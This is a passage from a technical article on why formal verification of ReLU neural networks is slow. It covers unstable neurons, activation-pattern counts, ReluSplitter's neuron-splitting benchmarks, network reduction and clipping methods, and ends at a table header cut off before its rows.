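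The 500-ReLU network seems to have been slow to verify partly because each node took a long time to process. No search on it got beyond 29,887 nodes, even among the 16% that ran out of time. On the 400-ReLU network, which is of similar size, one search explored 103,481 nodes and still finished within the limit. Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many weights in the 500-ReLU network were close to zero, and suspected that these enlarged the program and caused numerical problems for the solver. They set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second to zero, then rescaled the rest. Test error barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, while mean time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and timeouts from 16.45% to 3.23%. They don't report how many neurons were unstable afterwards, so some of the improvement could have come from having fewer unstable neurons.

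Some of those timeouts depended on the proof method as well as the query. An incomplete verifier based on the same kind of relaxation used to train the 500-ReLU network proved robustness for 372 images on which the exact verifier had timed out. The exact verifier's running time also depends on its underlying solver. On the small certified network, Gurobi took 3.52 seconds on average, while the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK took 18.92 and 35.78 seconds, and GLPK timed out on almost 4% of the images. All three runs used the same network, images and radius, so the truly unstable neurons were the same despite the tenfold difference in time.

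### Time spent on bounds

The verifier has to bound every neuron before the solver can start. On the small certified network, bounding took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds per query, and the search took 0.08. Bounding probably also took most of the time on the large certified network, where the mean time was 46 seconds even though 99% of queries needed at most one node.

The paper's bounding procedure, called progressive bounds tightening, computes interval bounds first and uses linear programs only for neurons whose phase is still open. For each of these neurons, the verifier solves at most two linear programs, one for the smallest pre-activation and one for the largest. It stops once the bounds determine the phase, because tighter bounds would not change how it encodes that ReLU. Similarly, it stops refining the bounds on a label's score once that label can no longer win.

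A neuron that interval bounds leave undetermined can therefore require solving two linear programs, even if the search never branches on it. This extra bounding work is a second reason why time should rise with the number of undetermined neurons, though its effect is much milder than that of the search, where each such neuron can double the number of cases. The mean times in the first table include both bounding and search.

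Tjeng and colleagues tested how much the search depends on these bounds by verifying the small certified network again with bounds that held for every possible image, instead of only for the box around each test image. Such bounds can be computed once and reused for all queries, but a ReLU that is stable near one picture of a 7 is rarely stable over all images. The mean number of search nodes rose from 1.91 to 649.63, and the mean solving time, excluding the time spent computing bounds, rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds.

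The network, images and radius were the same as before, so the same neurons were truly unstable, but with looser bounds the verifier could prove fewer neurons stable. This makes the ablation better evidence that bounds cause the difference in running time than a comparison between networks, which differ in many ways at once. It does not isolate the effect of the number of neurons left unproven, though, because looser bounds also enlarge the triangle of each neuron that was already unstable and rule out fewer labels.

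Another version of the test used symmetric bounds, which lie equally far below and above zero. Such a range always contains zero, so on its own it never shows that a ReLU is stable. The mean number of nodes rose to 1,279, and 3% of the queries timed out. Computing the bounds alone took 4,465 seconds on average.

### The same correlation in later studies

In 2018 Xiao and colleagues, including two of the three people who ran the MNIST experiment, called the number of ReLUs that need branching "the primary speed bottleneck of exact verification". They and others then trained networks to have fewer unstable neurons. But according to Ladner and colleagues, one benchmark in the verification competition contains networks altered to make stable neurons unstable without changing the function they compute, in order to make verification harder.

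*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) compares training methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The networks with more stable neurons generally took less time to verify. But at a radius of 0.3, one adversarially trained network had almost no stable neurons and was still quick to verify, because the verifier soon found counterexamples to many of its properties. Since a single counterexample ends the search, the correlation should be weaker when many properties are violated.

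In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested five current verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, and also found limits to using unstable neurons as a measure of difficulty. They considered the raw number of unstable neurons but used the fraction instead, so that they could compare networks of different sizes. This fraction had little effect on how often verifiers timed out when the margin was sensitive to only a few input coordinates.

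The initial number of unstable neurons can also overstate the work ahead, because it falls as the verifier splits the query. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that checks during the search for neurons that have become stable on the part of the region it is examining, so it no longer has to branch on them.

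## How many activation patterns an input region really contains

An activation pattern is the list of phases that a single input produces. The 2^U bound counts every combination of phases of U unstable neurons, but many of these combinations never occur, because the neurons all depend on the same inputs and the phase of one can restrict the phase of another. Each pattern that occurs needs only one linear program, so a query may need far fewer than 2^U.

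### Five patterns out of eight

The small network from the first worked example has three unstable neurons at radius 0.3, so eight patterns are conceivable. Each neuron changes phase along a line in the plane of x1 and x2: x1 + x2 = 0.5 for z1, x1 = x2 for z2, and x1 = 2·x2 + 0.1 for z3. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven cells, so at least one of the eight patterns is impossible for any input. Here the impossible pattern is z1 and z3 active with z2 inactive. If z2 is inactive, x1 is at most x2, and z3 can then be positive only if x2 is below −0.1. Both inputs are then negative, which makes z1 negative and therefore inactive.

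The box excludes two more patterns. Since x2 is at least 0.2 in the box, z3 can be positive only where x1 is above 0.5. There, z1 is above 0.2 and z2 is above 0.3, so whenever the third neuron is active, the other two are too. Five patterns remain. The last column of the table gives the minimum of each pattern's affine formula for the margin over the whole box, including points where the pattern does not occur.

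| Active neurons | Where the pattern occurs | Smallest margin there, within the box | Smallest value of the formula over the whole box |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | in the box | 0 | 0 |
| z1 | in the box | 0 | −0.1 |
| z2 | in the box | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| z1, z2 | in the box | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| z1, z2, z3 | in the box | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| z3 | only outside the box | none | −0.3 |
| z2, z3 | only outside the box | none | −0.9 |
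| z1, z3 | nowhere | none | 0.2 |

A rule gives the same count. If no three lines meet at one point, the number of cells in a convex part of the plane is one, plus the number of lines that cross it, plus the number of points inside it where two lines intersect. All three lines cross the box, but only one of their intersections, (0.25, 0.25), is inside it, so there are 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 cells.

### The count for one hidden layer

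With d inputs, each neuron in the first layer changes phase on a hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension d − 1. Let R(n, d) be the largest number of cells that n hyperplanes can create. The last hyperplane adds one cell for every existing cell that it cuts in two. The other n − 1 hyperplanes divide it into at most R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece cuts one cell. Hence

R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1),

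and the solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For three lines in a plane this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Hyperplanes in general position, for instance randomly chosen ones, always reach this maximum over the whole space.

If n is much larger than d, the sum is close to n^d/d!. A single layer with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, as many of each as an ACAS Xu network has, could have about 2 × 10^10 patterns, far fewer than 2^300. For a fixed number of inputs, the count grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, and some algorithms exploit this.

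If n is at most d, the sum is exactly 2^n, so the formula is no improvement on the 2^n bound. This is often the case for queries on image classifiers. The five MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues compared at radius 0.1 had 784 inputs and, on average, between 55 and 546 possibly unstable neurons. Even if all those neurons were in the first layer, the formula would allow 2^U patterns. The box may still exclude most of them, as it does in the small example, but we can't tell that from the general count.

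### Folds in deep networks

A neuron in a later layer changes phase on a surface that is flat within each cell created by the earlier layers but can bend where it crosses from one cell to the next. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows an example with two inputs, in which the straight boundaries of three first-layer neurons create seven cells. The boundary of a single second-layer neuron forms a closed ring that cuts six of them in two, bringing the total to 13. A fourth straight boundary could have raised the total to at most 11.

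Depth can increase the count much further. Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1, in which every layer computes

2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

A layer of two ReLUs can compute a function on [0, 1] that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which folds the interval in half. The first ReLU is always active and only the second is unstable. Each further layer of this kind folds the interval again and doubles the number of patterns, so k layers have k unstable neurons and produce all 2^k patterns. Ten layers give 1,024 patterns with one input variable, whereas ten neurons in a single layer would give at most 11. No general upper bound for deep networks can therefore be lower than 2^U, where U is the number of unstable neurons, even with one input variable.

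*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) explains why such networks should be rare. Along a line, a new pattern begins only where some neuron's pre-activation crosses zero. For a network to have many patterns along the line, a typical neuron has to cross zero many times, which requires either very steep slopes or coordinated biases. In the folding network, the unstable neuron in the tenth layer crosses zero 512 times, with a slope of 512. If slopes are moderate and biases random, each neuron crosses zero only a few times per unit of length on average, so the number of patterns along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons, regardless of depth.

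Their theorem extends this argument to d inputs. For a network with N neurons, where N is at least d, the expected number of patterns in a cube is at most

volume of the cube × (T·N)^d / d!,

where T is a constant. The theorem makes four assumptions about the random parameters:

1. The weights have a joint probability density, so no exact coincidences among them occur.
2. The biases have a density too, even once the weights and the other biases are known.
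3. The slope of every neuron with respect to the input is bounded on average, including all its higher moments.
4. The density of the biases is bounded, so that they do not cluster at particular values.

T depends on the bounds in the last two assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover networks that reuse weights, such as convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick believe a similar result holds for them.

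The theorem also requires the cube to exceed a minimum size, since for a tiny cube the formula would fall below one, although at least one pattern always occurs. If the network has fewer neurons than inputs, the bound per unit of volume is just 2^N. This applies to both fully connected networks in the MNIST experiment, which had at most 500 ReLUs. The theorem is strong evidence that depth alone does not multiply patterns in typical networks, but it gives no useful count for an image query on a network of that size.

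### Counts in random and trained networks

The assumptions about slopes and biases are reasonable for a freshly initialised network, but training may not preserve them. Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted patterns during training. Their program adds neurons one at a time and keeps a list of cells. A neuron cuts a cell if its pre-activation is positive at some corners of the cell and negative at others.

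In an experiment on MNIST, networks of several shapes began training with about N²/2 activation patterns in a plane through the origin and two training images, where N is the number of neurons. N random lines would divide the plane into about as many pieces. Over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the count fell slightly and then recovered. Another experiment used a task that rewarded a high count, in which a network with three layers of 32 neurons had to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. It began with about 96²/2 = 4,608 patterns, and the number rose with the amount of memorised data, but only by a small constant factor. The same architecture can produce 256^3, or about 17 million, patterns in the unit square if each layer folds both inputs into 16 pieces, using 16 ReLUs per input.

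In other counts, too, depth makes little difference at initialisation. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows a shallow random network with 114 linear pieces and a deep one with 110. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest that shallow networks have slightly more regions.

All the MNIST counts, however, come from lines and planes that extend far beyond any one image, while a robustness query concerns a small box in all 784 dimensions. The density of patterns near an input can also change while their total number stays the same. Hanin and Rolnick show that multiplying every bias by the same constant stretches the arrangement of cells, so larger biases tend to leave fewer patterns in a box of fixed size. Their earlier *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) gives a result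 closer to an individual query. It shows that, at initialisation, the average distance from a sample point to the nearest cell boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. In their experiments this distance stayed roughly the same during training.

More recent work suggests that the density of boundaries near the data can fall late in training. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) defines a measure of how densely boundaries lie around typical inputs, averaged over small random changes to the biases. Among neurons that affect the output, those that add most to this measure have a pre-activation that is close to zero and changes quickly with the input. The same two conditions make a neuron likely to be unstable in a small box. Patel and Montúfar cite experiments by Humayun and others in which the number of regions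 near the training data dropped late in training while adversarial robustness improved, and they replicated similar experiments. This drop need not conflict with the steady counts of 2019, which came from whole planes and, on MNIST, from only 20 epochs. It suggests that queries around training images may become easier late in training, but neither group measured verification time.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a linear region in the literature. One of their example networks has two inputs and six ReLUs, which allows 64 conceivable patterns. Only seven occur, two of them on parts of a single line, and the network computes three different affine functions. Exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. (#P is the class of problems that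 count the solutions of an NP problem, so a fast method for a #P-hard problem would also solve 3-SAT.) With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard.

Predicting verification time from the exact number of patterns therefore takes a lot of computation. It is easier to sample inputs and record their patterns, as Troxell and colleagues do for one of their measures, but a sample can miss small cells. The algorithm in *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (2024) finds every cell by fixing one neuron's phase at a time and following only the branches that contain some input. It then subdivides each cell using the neurons of the next layer.

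### Impossible patterns that stay open

A query with few patterns can still take a long time, because a branch-and-bound verifier doesn't start with a list of the patterns that occur. It must either prove the property for each combination of phases it fixes or show that no input produces that combination.

Suppose the query on the small network at radius 0.3 is whether the margin stays above −0.5. It does, since the smallest margin is −0.4. But a verifier that fixes phases without using the inequalities they imply would use the last column of the table. It could not verify the bound for the pattern in which only z2 is active, because the formula reaches −0.6 there. It would also fail on the pattern with z2 and z3 active, where the formula reaches −0.9, even though no input in the box has that pattern.

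The clipping method of Zhou and colleagues avoids this work. Once the verifier has made z3 active, every remaining input must satisfy x1 ≥ 2·x2 + 0.1. Since x2 is at least 0.2, x1 must be at least 0.5, and since x1 is at most 0.8, x2 must be at most 0.35. On this smaller box, z1 lies between 0.2 and 0.65 and z2 between 0.15 and 0.6. Both are now stable, so the verifier rules out the three impossible patterns without splitting again. The method also tests whether a new constraint fails everywhere in the current box. If it does, the phases contradict each other and the verifier closes the branch.

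Contradictions are harder to detect in deep networks. The inequality for a first-layer neuron is exact, but for a later neuron the verifier usually has only a linear bound built from relaxations of earlier unstable neurons. These relaxations allow combinations of neuron values that no input produces, so two phases that exclude each other may look compatible. The verifier then has to split on more of the earlier neurons before it can detect the contradiction. The number of impossible branches it explores depends on how tight its bounds are, so two verifiers can explore different numbers of them for the same network and box.

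### One bound for many patterns

A large number of patterns does not by itself make a proof slow, since a single bound can cover many of them. Take a network with 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, with one ReLU per input and

margin = 1 + ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + ... + ReLU(x100).

The signs of the inputs are independent, so all 2^100 patterns occur. But ReLU outputs are never negative, so the margin is at least 1 and interval arithmetic proves the property immediately. All 100 neurons remain unstable, but the verifier doesn't have to determine their phases.

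Bounds often let a verifier handle several activation patterns without checking each one. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* gives an example with four hidden neurons and therefore 16 conceivable patterns. Linear programming first tightens one neuron's range from [−0.16, 0.9] to [0, 0.9], so that neuron is always active and eight patterns remain. The verifier then splits on a second neuron. In the branch where this neuron is inactive, the lower bound on one output exceeds the upper bound on the other by 0.0001, which proves the property for all four patterns in that branch, whether or not any input produces them.

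The running time of branch-and-bound thus depends on how many parts the verifier must split the region into before its bound is good enough on each. If the true margin is large compared with the relaxation error, one part may be enough even if it contains a huge number of patterns.

### Verifying region by region

A verifier can also go through the patterns one by one. It computes the pattern of one input and writes down the inequalities that define the cell of inputs with the same pattern. A linear program finds the smallest margin in the cell, and further linear programs identify which inequalities form its walls. The verifier crosses a wall by switching the phase of the corresponding neuron, which gives the pattern of the neighbouring cell. It repeats these steps until it finds no new cells in the region.

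This method visits every pattern that occurs and no others. It would examine five cells on the small network at radius 0.3 and 2^100 cells on the network with 100 inputs, even though interval arithmetic settles that second query immediately.

Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all choices of weights in a fully connected network, a cell has on average at most 2d neighbours, however many neurons there are. The number of walls to cross is therefore at most about d times the number of cells, so the exponential growth comes mainly from the number of cells. In their experiments with trained networks, the average number of neighbours quickly approached 2d as networks grew, and cells that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than others.

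*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses enumeration for a problem in which the amount of computation does depend mainly on the number of cells. A barrier certificate proves that a moving system, such as a robot, is safe. It is a function h on the system's states that is positive at all starting states and negative at all unsafe ones, and no trajectory can leave the set where h is at least zero. When h is a ReLU network, the last condition means that on every linear piece that meets the boundary h = 0, the system's motion must not point towards negative values of h.

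Ren and colleagues call these pieces valid regions. Their program takes one point where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds a valid region. It moves from each valid region to its neighbours along the boundary, then checks the condition in each region separately. They applied it to 25 networks for four systems. The table lists some of these networks, with enumeration time as a multiple of the time for the first network.

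| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Valid regions | Relative enumeration time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 48 | 1 |
| 2 | 128 + 128 | 408 | 454 |
| 3 | 96 + 96 | 15,558 | 5,084 |
| 4 | 24 + 24 | 11,522 | 6,198 |
| 6 | 12 + 12 | 7,728 | 8,544 |

Network size is a poor predictor of enumeration time. The six-input network, with 24 hidden neurons, took about 19 times as long to enumerate as the two-input network with 256, and it has about 19 times as many valid regions. Within each of the four systems, networks with more valid regions took longer to enumerate, with a single exception. Across all 25 networks, the rank correlation between the number of valid regions and enumeration time is about 0.79.

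Time rose faster than the number of regions, however. The network with 11,522 regions had 240 times as many as the smallest case but took about 6,200 times as long, so the average time per region was about 26 times as long. Time per region also differs between systems, and the six-input network took longest although two others had more regions.

Enumeration took most of the total time in nearly every case that Ren and colleagues report in full. The main exception was a six-input network with two layers of eight neurons and 687 valid regions, where enumeration took only about 13% of the time. Most of the rest went into proving the conditions inside the regions, because the system's equations of motion are nonlinear. In a robustness query, the corresponding step is to solve one linear program per region, but a verifier that bounds many regions together may not have to solve most of them.

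## Adding and removing unstable neurons without changing the function

In the MNIST experiment, networks with more unstable neurons tended to take longer to verify, but they also differed in training, accuracy and the functions they computed, any of which could explain the difference in time. A better test changes the number of unstable neurons while keeping the function fixed. This also fixes the answer to the query, the smallest margin and the distance to the nearest violation, because they depend only on the function and the input region.

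In *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), Li and Nguyen present ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that some stable neurons become unstable while the output stays the same for every input. They built it to make harder benchmarks for verifiers, but their results are also evidence about what makes a query hard.

### Turning one stable neuron into two unstable ones

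In the small example network at radius 0.15, z1 lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the neuron is always active and ReLU(z1) = z1. Any number equals a threshold, plus its excess over the threshold, minus its shortfall below it. With a threshold of 0.5 this gives

z1 = ReLU(z1 − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − z1) + 0.5.

Both new pre-activations range from −0.3 to 0.3, so two unstable neurons have replaced one stable neuron. The network now has three unstable neurons instead of one, and the maximum number of cases rises from two to eight.

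As a replacement for ReLU(z1), this identity works only where z1 is not negative. At the input (0, 0), which is outside the box, z1 is −0.5. The original neuron outputs 0 there, but the right-hand side is −0.5. ReluSplitter avoids the problem with a third neuron in an added layer. For a neuron with pre-activation z and a threshold τ, it computes

a = ReLU(p·(z − τ)), b = ReLU(−q·(z − τ)), output = ReLU(a/p − b/q + τ),

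where p and q are positive scaling factors. With p = q = 1, the expression inside the last ReLU is the identity above. It always equals z, so the output is ReLU(z) for every input, inside the box or outside it. The third neuron has the same pre-activation as the original and is therefore stable wherever the original was.

The outputs of the layer's other neurons also have to pass through the added layer. ReluSplitter gives each of them a forwarding neuron with a single weight of 1. The forwarding neuron is stable because its input is never negative. Splitting s neurons in a layer of k produces two layers with 2k + s neurons in total.

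The new neurons are unstable only if τ lies between the bounds on z. In a fully connected layer, ReluSplitter picks τ at random from that range for each stable neuron. A convolutional filter applies the same weights and bias at many positions in the image, so all positions must share one τ. ReluSplitter therefore looks for a value that makes the new neurons unstable at as many positions as possible.

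The two neurons in each new pair, a and b, are never active together, and both are inactive only where z equals τ exactly. Ignoring those ties, each pair at most doubles the number of activation patterns that occur. Splitting s neurons therefore multiplies that number by at most 2^s, even though it multiplies the 2^U limit by 4^s.

The rewriting can also weaken the relaxation, depending on the threshold. On the small network at radius 0.15, the true minimum margin is 0.2 both before and after rewriting. The triangle relaxation proved a margin of at least 0.05 on the original network. With τ = 0.5 it still proves 0.05, but with τ = 0.35 it proves only 0.0125. The error from the new pair is largest where z1 = τ, and at τ = 0.35 the inputs that satisfy this include (0.5, 0.35), where the error from z2 is also large. If the property required the margin to exceed 0.03, a verifier could prove it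 without splitting on the original network but not on the one rewritten with τ = 0.35.

### Four benchmarks and four verifiers

Li and Nguyen used four benchmarks from the verification competition. ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC contain fully connected networks, and Oval21 and SRI ResNet contain convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They kept 350 queries that verifiers could solve within 60 seconds on ACAS Xu or 120 seconds on the others. They then rewrote the first ReLU layer of each network, splitting every always-active neuron in the fully connected networks and every filter in the convolutional ones.

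The rewritten networks are also larger and deeper, so each query needed a control of the same size. For the control, they used the same three-neuron structure but computed

a = ReLU(p·z), b = ReLU((1 − p)·z), output = ReLU(a + b),

with p between 0 and 1. If z is always positive, then so are all three pre-activations, and the network grows without gaining an unstable neuron. Both modified versions had three times the original time limit. The team ran every version five times with different random seeds and compared the median times.

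The table gives the added time as a multiple of the original time, so 0 means no change and 1 means verification took twice as long. Marabou and nnenum, which often time out on convolutional networks, ran only on the fully connected ones.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Same-size control, mean | Unstable version, mean | Unstable version, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
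| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| MNIST_FC | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 |
| MNIST_FC | Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 |
| MNIST_FC | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 |
| MNIST_FC | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 |
| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 |
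| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 |

In every row the version with more unstable neurons was slower on average than the control, but the medians are much lower than the means. On MNIST_FC, half of the queries took α,β-CROWN at most 10% longer, while the worst took about 150 times as long. Li and Nguyen say they had selected easy queries, many of them trivial, on which a verifier spends most of its time loading libraries and reading files. Queries that were harder to begin with tended to slow down more.

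Some rewritten queries became too hard to settle within the time limit. All four verifiers had solved the 41 original MNIST_FC queries, but on the rewritten ones nnenum had 1 timeout, α,β-CROWN had 3 and Marabou had 13, while NeuralSAT had none. On Oval21 and SRI ResNet, 55 rewritten queries timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, and only 7 of them were solved with a 20-minute limit. Because of the timeouts, the averages in the table understate the slowdown. No verifier gave contradictory answers to different versions of a query, as expected if the rewriting preserves the function.

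The near-zero result for α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu may support the idea that unstable neurons slow verification mainly because verifiers branch on them. According to Zhou and colleagues, verifiers commonly solve this benchmark by splitting inputs. If a verifier never branches on neurons, extra unstable ones can slow it only by loosening bounds and adding computation to each subproblem. But α,β-CROWN takes only about a second on most ACAS Xu queries, and much of that is probably start-up time, which could hide a small effect.

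The control works less well for convolutional networks, because a filter that is stable at some image positions may be unstable at others. At those positions, the control replaces one unstable neuron with two. The two always share a phase, but a verifier may not detect this. The controls for Oval21 and SRI ResNet therefore probably also contain extra unstable neurons, which would make the comparison understate the effect of instability. Li and Nguyen don't explain why α,β-CROWN timed out on some SRI ResNet controls although it quickly solved both the original and the destabilised versions, but these extra neurons might be part of the reason.

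### Deleting stable neurons

Removing stable neurons is another way to test whether network size matters. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) describe a method that shrinks a network before verification but keeps every neuron whose phase the bounds do not determine. They call the reduced network a REDNet.

On the small network at radius 0.15, the method deletes z3, which is always inactive. It merges the always-active neurons of each layer, such as z1, into a smaller set, with one new neuron for each neuron in the next layer. If a merged neuron's value could be negative, the method adds a constant to keep it active and subtracts the constant afterwards. The method could instead delete z1 and let the margin take x1 + x2 − 0.5 directly from the inputs, but that would create a connection that skips a layer, which some verifiers cannot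 handle.

The reduction starts at the last hidden layer. In a digit classifier, the output layer has only ten neurons, so hundreds of always-active neurons can be merged into ten. The layer before it then feeds into a much smaller layer, so its always-active neurons can also be merged into fewer. Unlike ReluSplitter's rewriting, the reduction is exact only inside the input region, so a query on a different region needs its own reduced network.

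Zhong and colleagues report that reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs on average, and up to 95 times fewer. Yet α,β-CROWN became only 1.5 times faster on average, and VeriNet, another exact verifier, became 1.6 times faster and verified 25.9% more properties. These figures come from older verifiers and different benchmarks, so they can't be compared directly with those for ReluSplitter. But they suggest that most of the running time does not come from stable neurons, even when most of a network's neurons are stable.

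### Stabilising neurons during the search

A verifier can also reduce the number of unstable neurons without changing the network, by finding neurons that become stable as it splits the query. VeriStable, from *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, uses linear programs to find these neurons and solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, the verifier it extends. But VeriStable also explores branches in parallel and restarts slow searches, so the twelvefold gain reflects the combined effect of all three changes.

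The clipping method of Zhou and colleagues gets similar information without solving linear programs in every branch. One version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box, as in the earlier example with z3 active. The other, complete clipping, uses the new constraint directly to bound individual neurons.

In the rewritten example network with τ = 0.5 and radius 0.15, suppose the verifier makes ReLU(z1 − 0.5) active, which requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Each input can still take any value between 0.35 and 0.65 if the other is large enough, so relaxed clipping leaves the box unchanged, and the bounds on the partner neuron's pre-activation, 0.5 − z1, stay at −0.3 and 0.3. Complete clipping uses the constraint z1 ≥ 0.5 to lower the upper bound to 0, so the partner is inactive and the verifier doesn't need to split on it.

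Complete clipping is fast because, with one constraint, it has to optimise only one variable. To find the smallest value of c·x + d over a box with centre m and half-widths r(j), subject to g·x + h ≤ 0, it maximises

(c + βg)·m − sum over j of |c(j) + βg(j)|·r(j) + d + βh

over β ≥ 0. This function of β consists of straight segments that meet where some c(j) + βg(j) is zero, and its slope never increases. The program sorts these meeting points and takes the one where the slope stops being positive, or β = 0 if the slope is never positive. The result is the exact minimum for one constraint. For several constraints, the program adjusts one β at a time, which gives a valid bound but not always the best one. On a hard ACAS Xu query this took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi, even with Gurobi limited to ten iterations.

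Clipping also works when the verifier splits inputs. The constraint then comes from the bound on the output. On the original small network at radius 0.15, the relaxation gave a margin of at least 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.65. Suppose the property requires a margin above 0.1. The bound already proves this except where

0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 ≤ 0.75,

and the smallest box around those inputs has x1 between 0.35 and 0.45 and x2 between 0.35 and about 0.383. On this box, z2 lies between about −0.033 and 0.1, so its triangle is smaller, and a second pass proves a margin of at least 0.175. The verifier has finished without splitting anything. Yet z2 is still unstable, so clipping can shorten a proof without reducing the number of unstable neurons.

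### Fewer subproblems, not always less time

On ACAS Xu, relaxed clipping cut the total number of subproblems from 7.2 million to 3.1 million, and complete clipping cut it to 1.5 million. Most of these queries were already easy, and the gains were much larger on the hard ones. One hard query that α,β-CROWN could not finish within its two-minute limit took 9.2 seconds with relaxed clipping and 6.9 seconds with complete clipping. Zhou and colleagues also tried to prove the stability of two neural controllers for a simulated drone. Both runs reached the three-day limit without clipping but finished in about 22 and 29 hours with complete clipping.

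These gains came from splitting inputs, but clipping also reduced the number of subproblems in image benchmarks where the verifier splits neurons. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark, the mean number of subproblems per proved image fell from 1,536 to 153, and the number of proved images rose from 119 to 126. The mean time fell less, from 8.15 to 6.59 seconds.

The extra bounding can take longer than solving the subproblems it avoids. On a CIFAR-10 network, Zhou and colleagues applied complete clipping to varying numbers of unstable neurons per layer, starting with those they expected to loosen the final bound most.

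| Neurons tightened per layer | Images proved | Mean subproblems | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 s |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 s |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 s |
| all unstable neurons | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 s |

Tightening every unstable neuron cut the number of subproblems by more than two thirds but nearly doubled the time. The best number of neurons to tighten depends on the benchmark. On a benchmark from the control of dynamical systems, time fell steadily as the program tightened more neurons, from 13.37 seconds with none to 7.66 seconds with all of them.

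### Number of unstable neurons, looser bounds and network size

ReluSplitter's results show that verification time depends partly on how a network represents a function. Two networks that compute the same function on the same region can differ in running time by a factor of more than 100, so no measure based only on the function, such as its smallest margin, can fully predict running time.

Network size explains little of the slowdown. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, the mean change in verification time for the same-size control was between −23% and +58%, whereas the destabilised networks often took several times as long. The modest speed-up from deleting stable neurons also suggests that size has little effect.

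The experiment does not separate the effect of having more unstable neurons from the effect of a looser relaxation. Each new pair gives the verifier more neurons to branch on, but it also adds two triangles, whose errors can weaken the bound in every subproblem. Evidence from clipping has the same limitation, because clipping stabilises some neurons and shrinks the triangles of others. The two effects are closely linked, and Zhou and colleagues even define an unstable neuron as one whose relaxation has some error.

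The effects could be separated to some extent by varying the threshold τ. If the original pre-activation ranges from l to u, each triangle in the new pair has a largest error of

(τ − l)·(u − τ)/(u − l)

before scaling. For z1 this is 0.15 at τ = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at τ = 0.21, and both values produce two unstable neurons. If queries slowed down equally at both thresholds, the number of neurons would be the likely cause, and if they slowed down much less at 0.21, it would be the looser relaxation. Li and Nguyen chose τ at random for the fully connected networks and did not report how the slowdown varied with it.

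It is also unclear how far these results apply to differences between trained networks. ReluSplitter adds unstable neurons in pairs with opposite phases, a structure that training is unlikely to produce so regularly, and the experiment changed only the first ReLU layer. The incoming weights of the two neurons in each pair are negative multiples of each other, so a preprocessing program could find the pairs, merge them and recover a network as easy to verify as the original.

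## Training networks that are easy to verify

ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify without changing its function, whereas training a network to be faster to verify changes the function too. Verification may then be faster because the bounds are tighter and fewer neurons are unstable, or because the new function is cruder and classifies fewer images correctly, so the verification time is hard to interpret without the network's accuracy.

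### Four kinds of network

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* uses the same 200 CIFAR-10 queries to compare ordinary training, adversarial training and two penalties on unstable neurons. All the networks share one small convolutional architecture, and the other methods started from the ordinarily trained network. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran for up to 180 seconds per query at a radius of 2/255, which lets each colour value change by up to two of its 256 levels. A separate test on 50 queries adds SABR, a certified training method.

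In the table, "under attack" means accuracy on images that a standard attack has perturbed. The last column averages over proofs and timeouts only, because a verifier usually finds counterexamples quickly.

| Training | Queries | Accuracy | Under attack | Proved robust | Stable neurons | Mean time |
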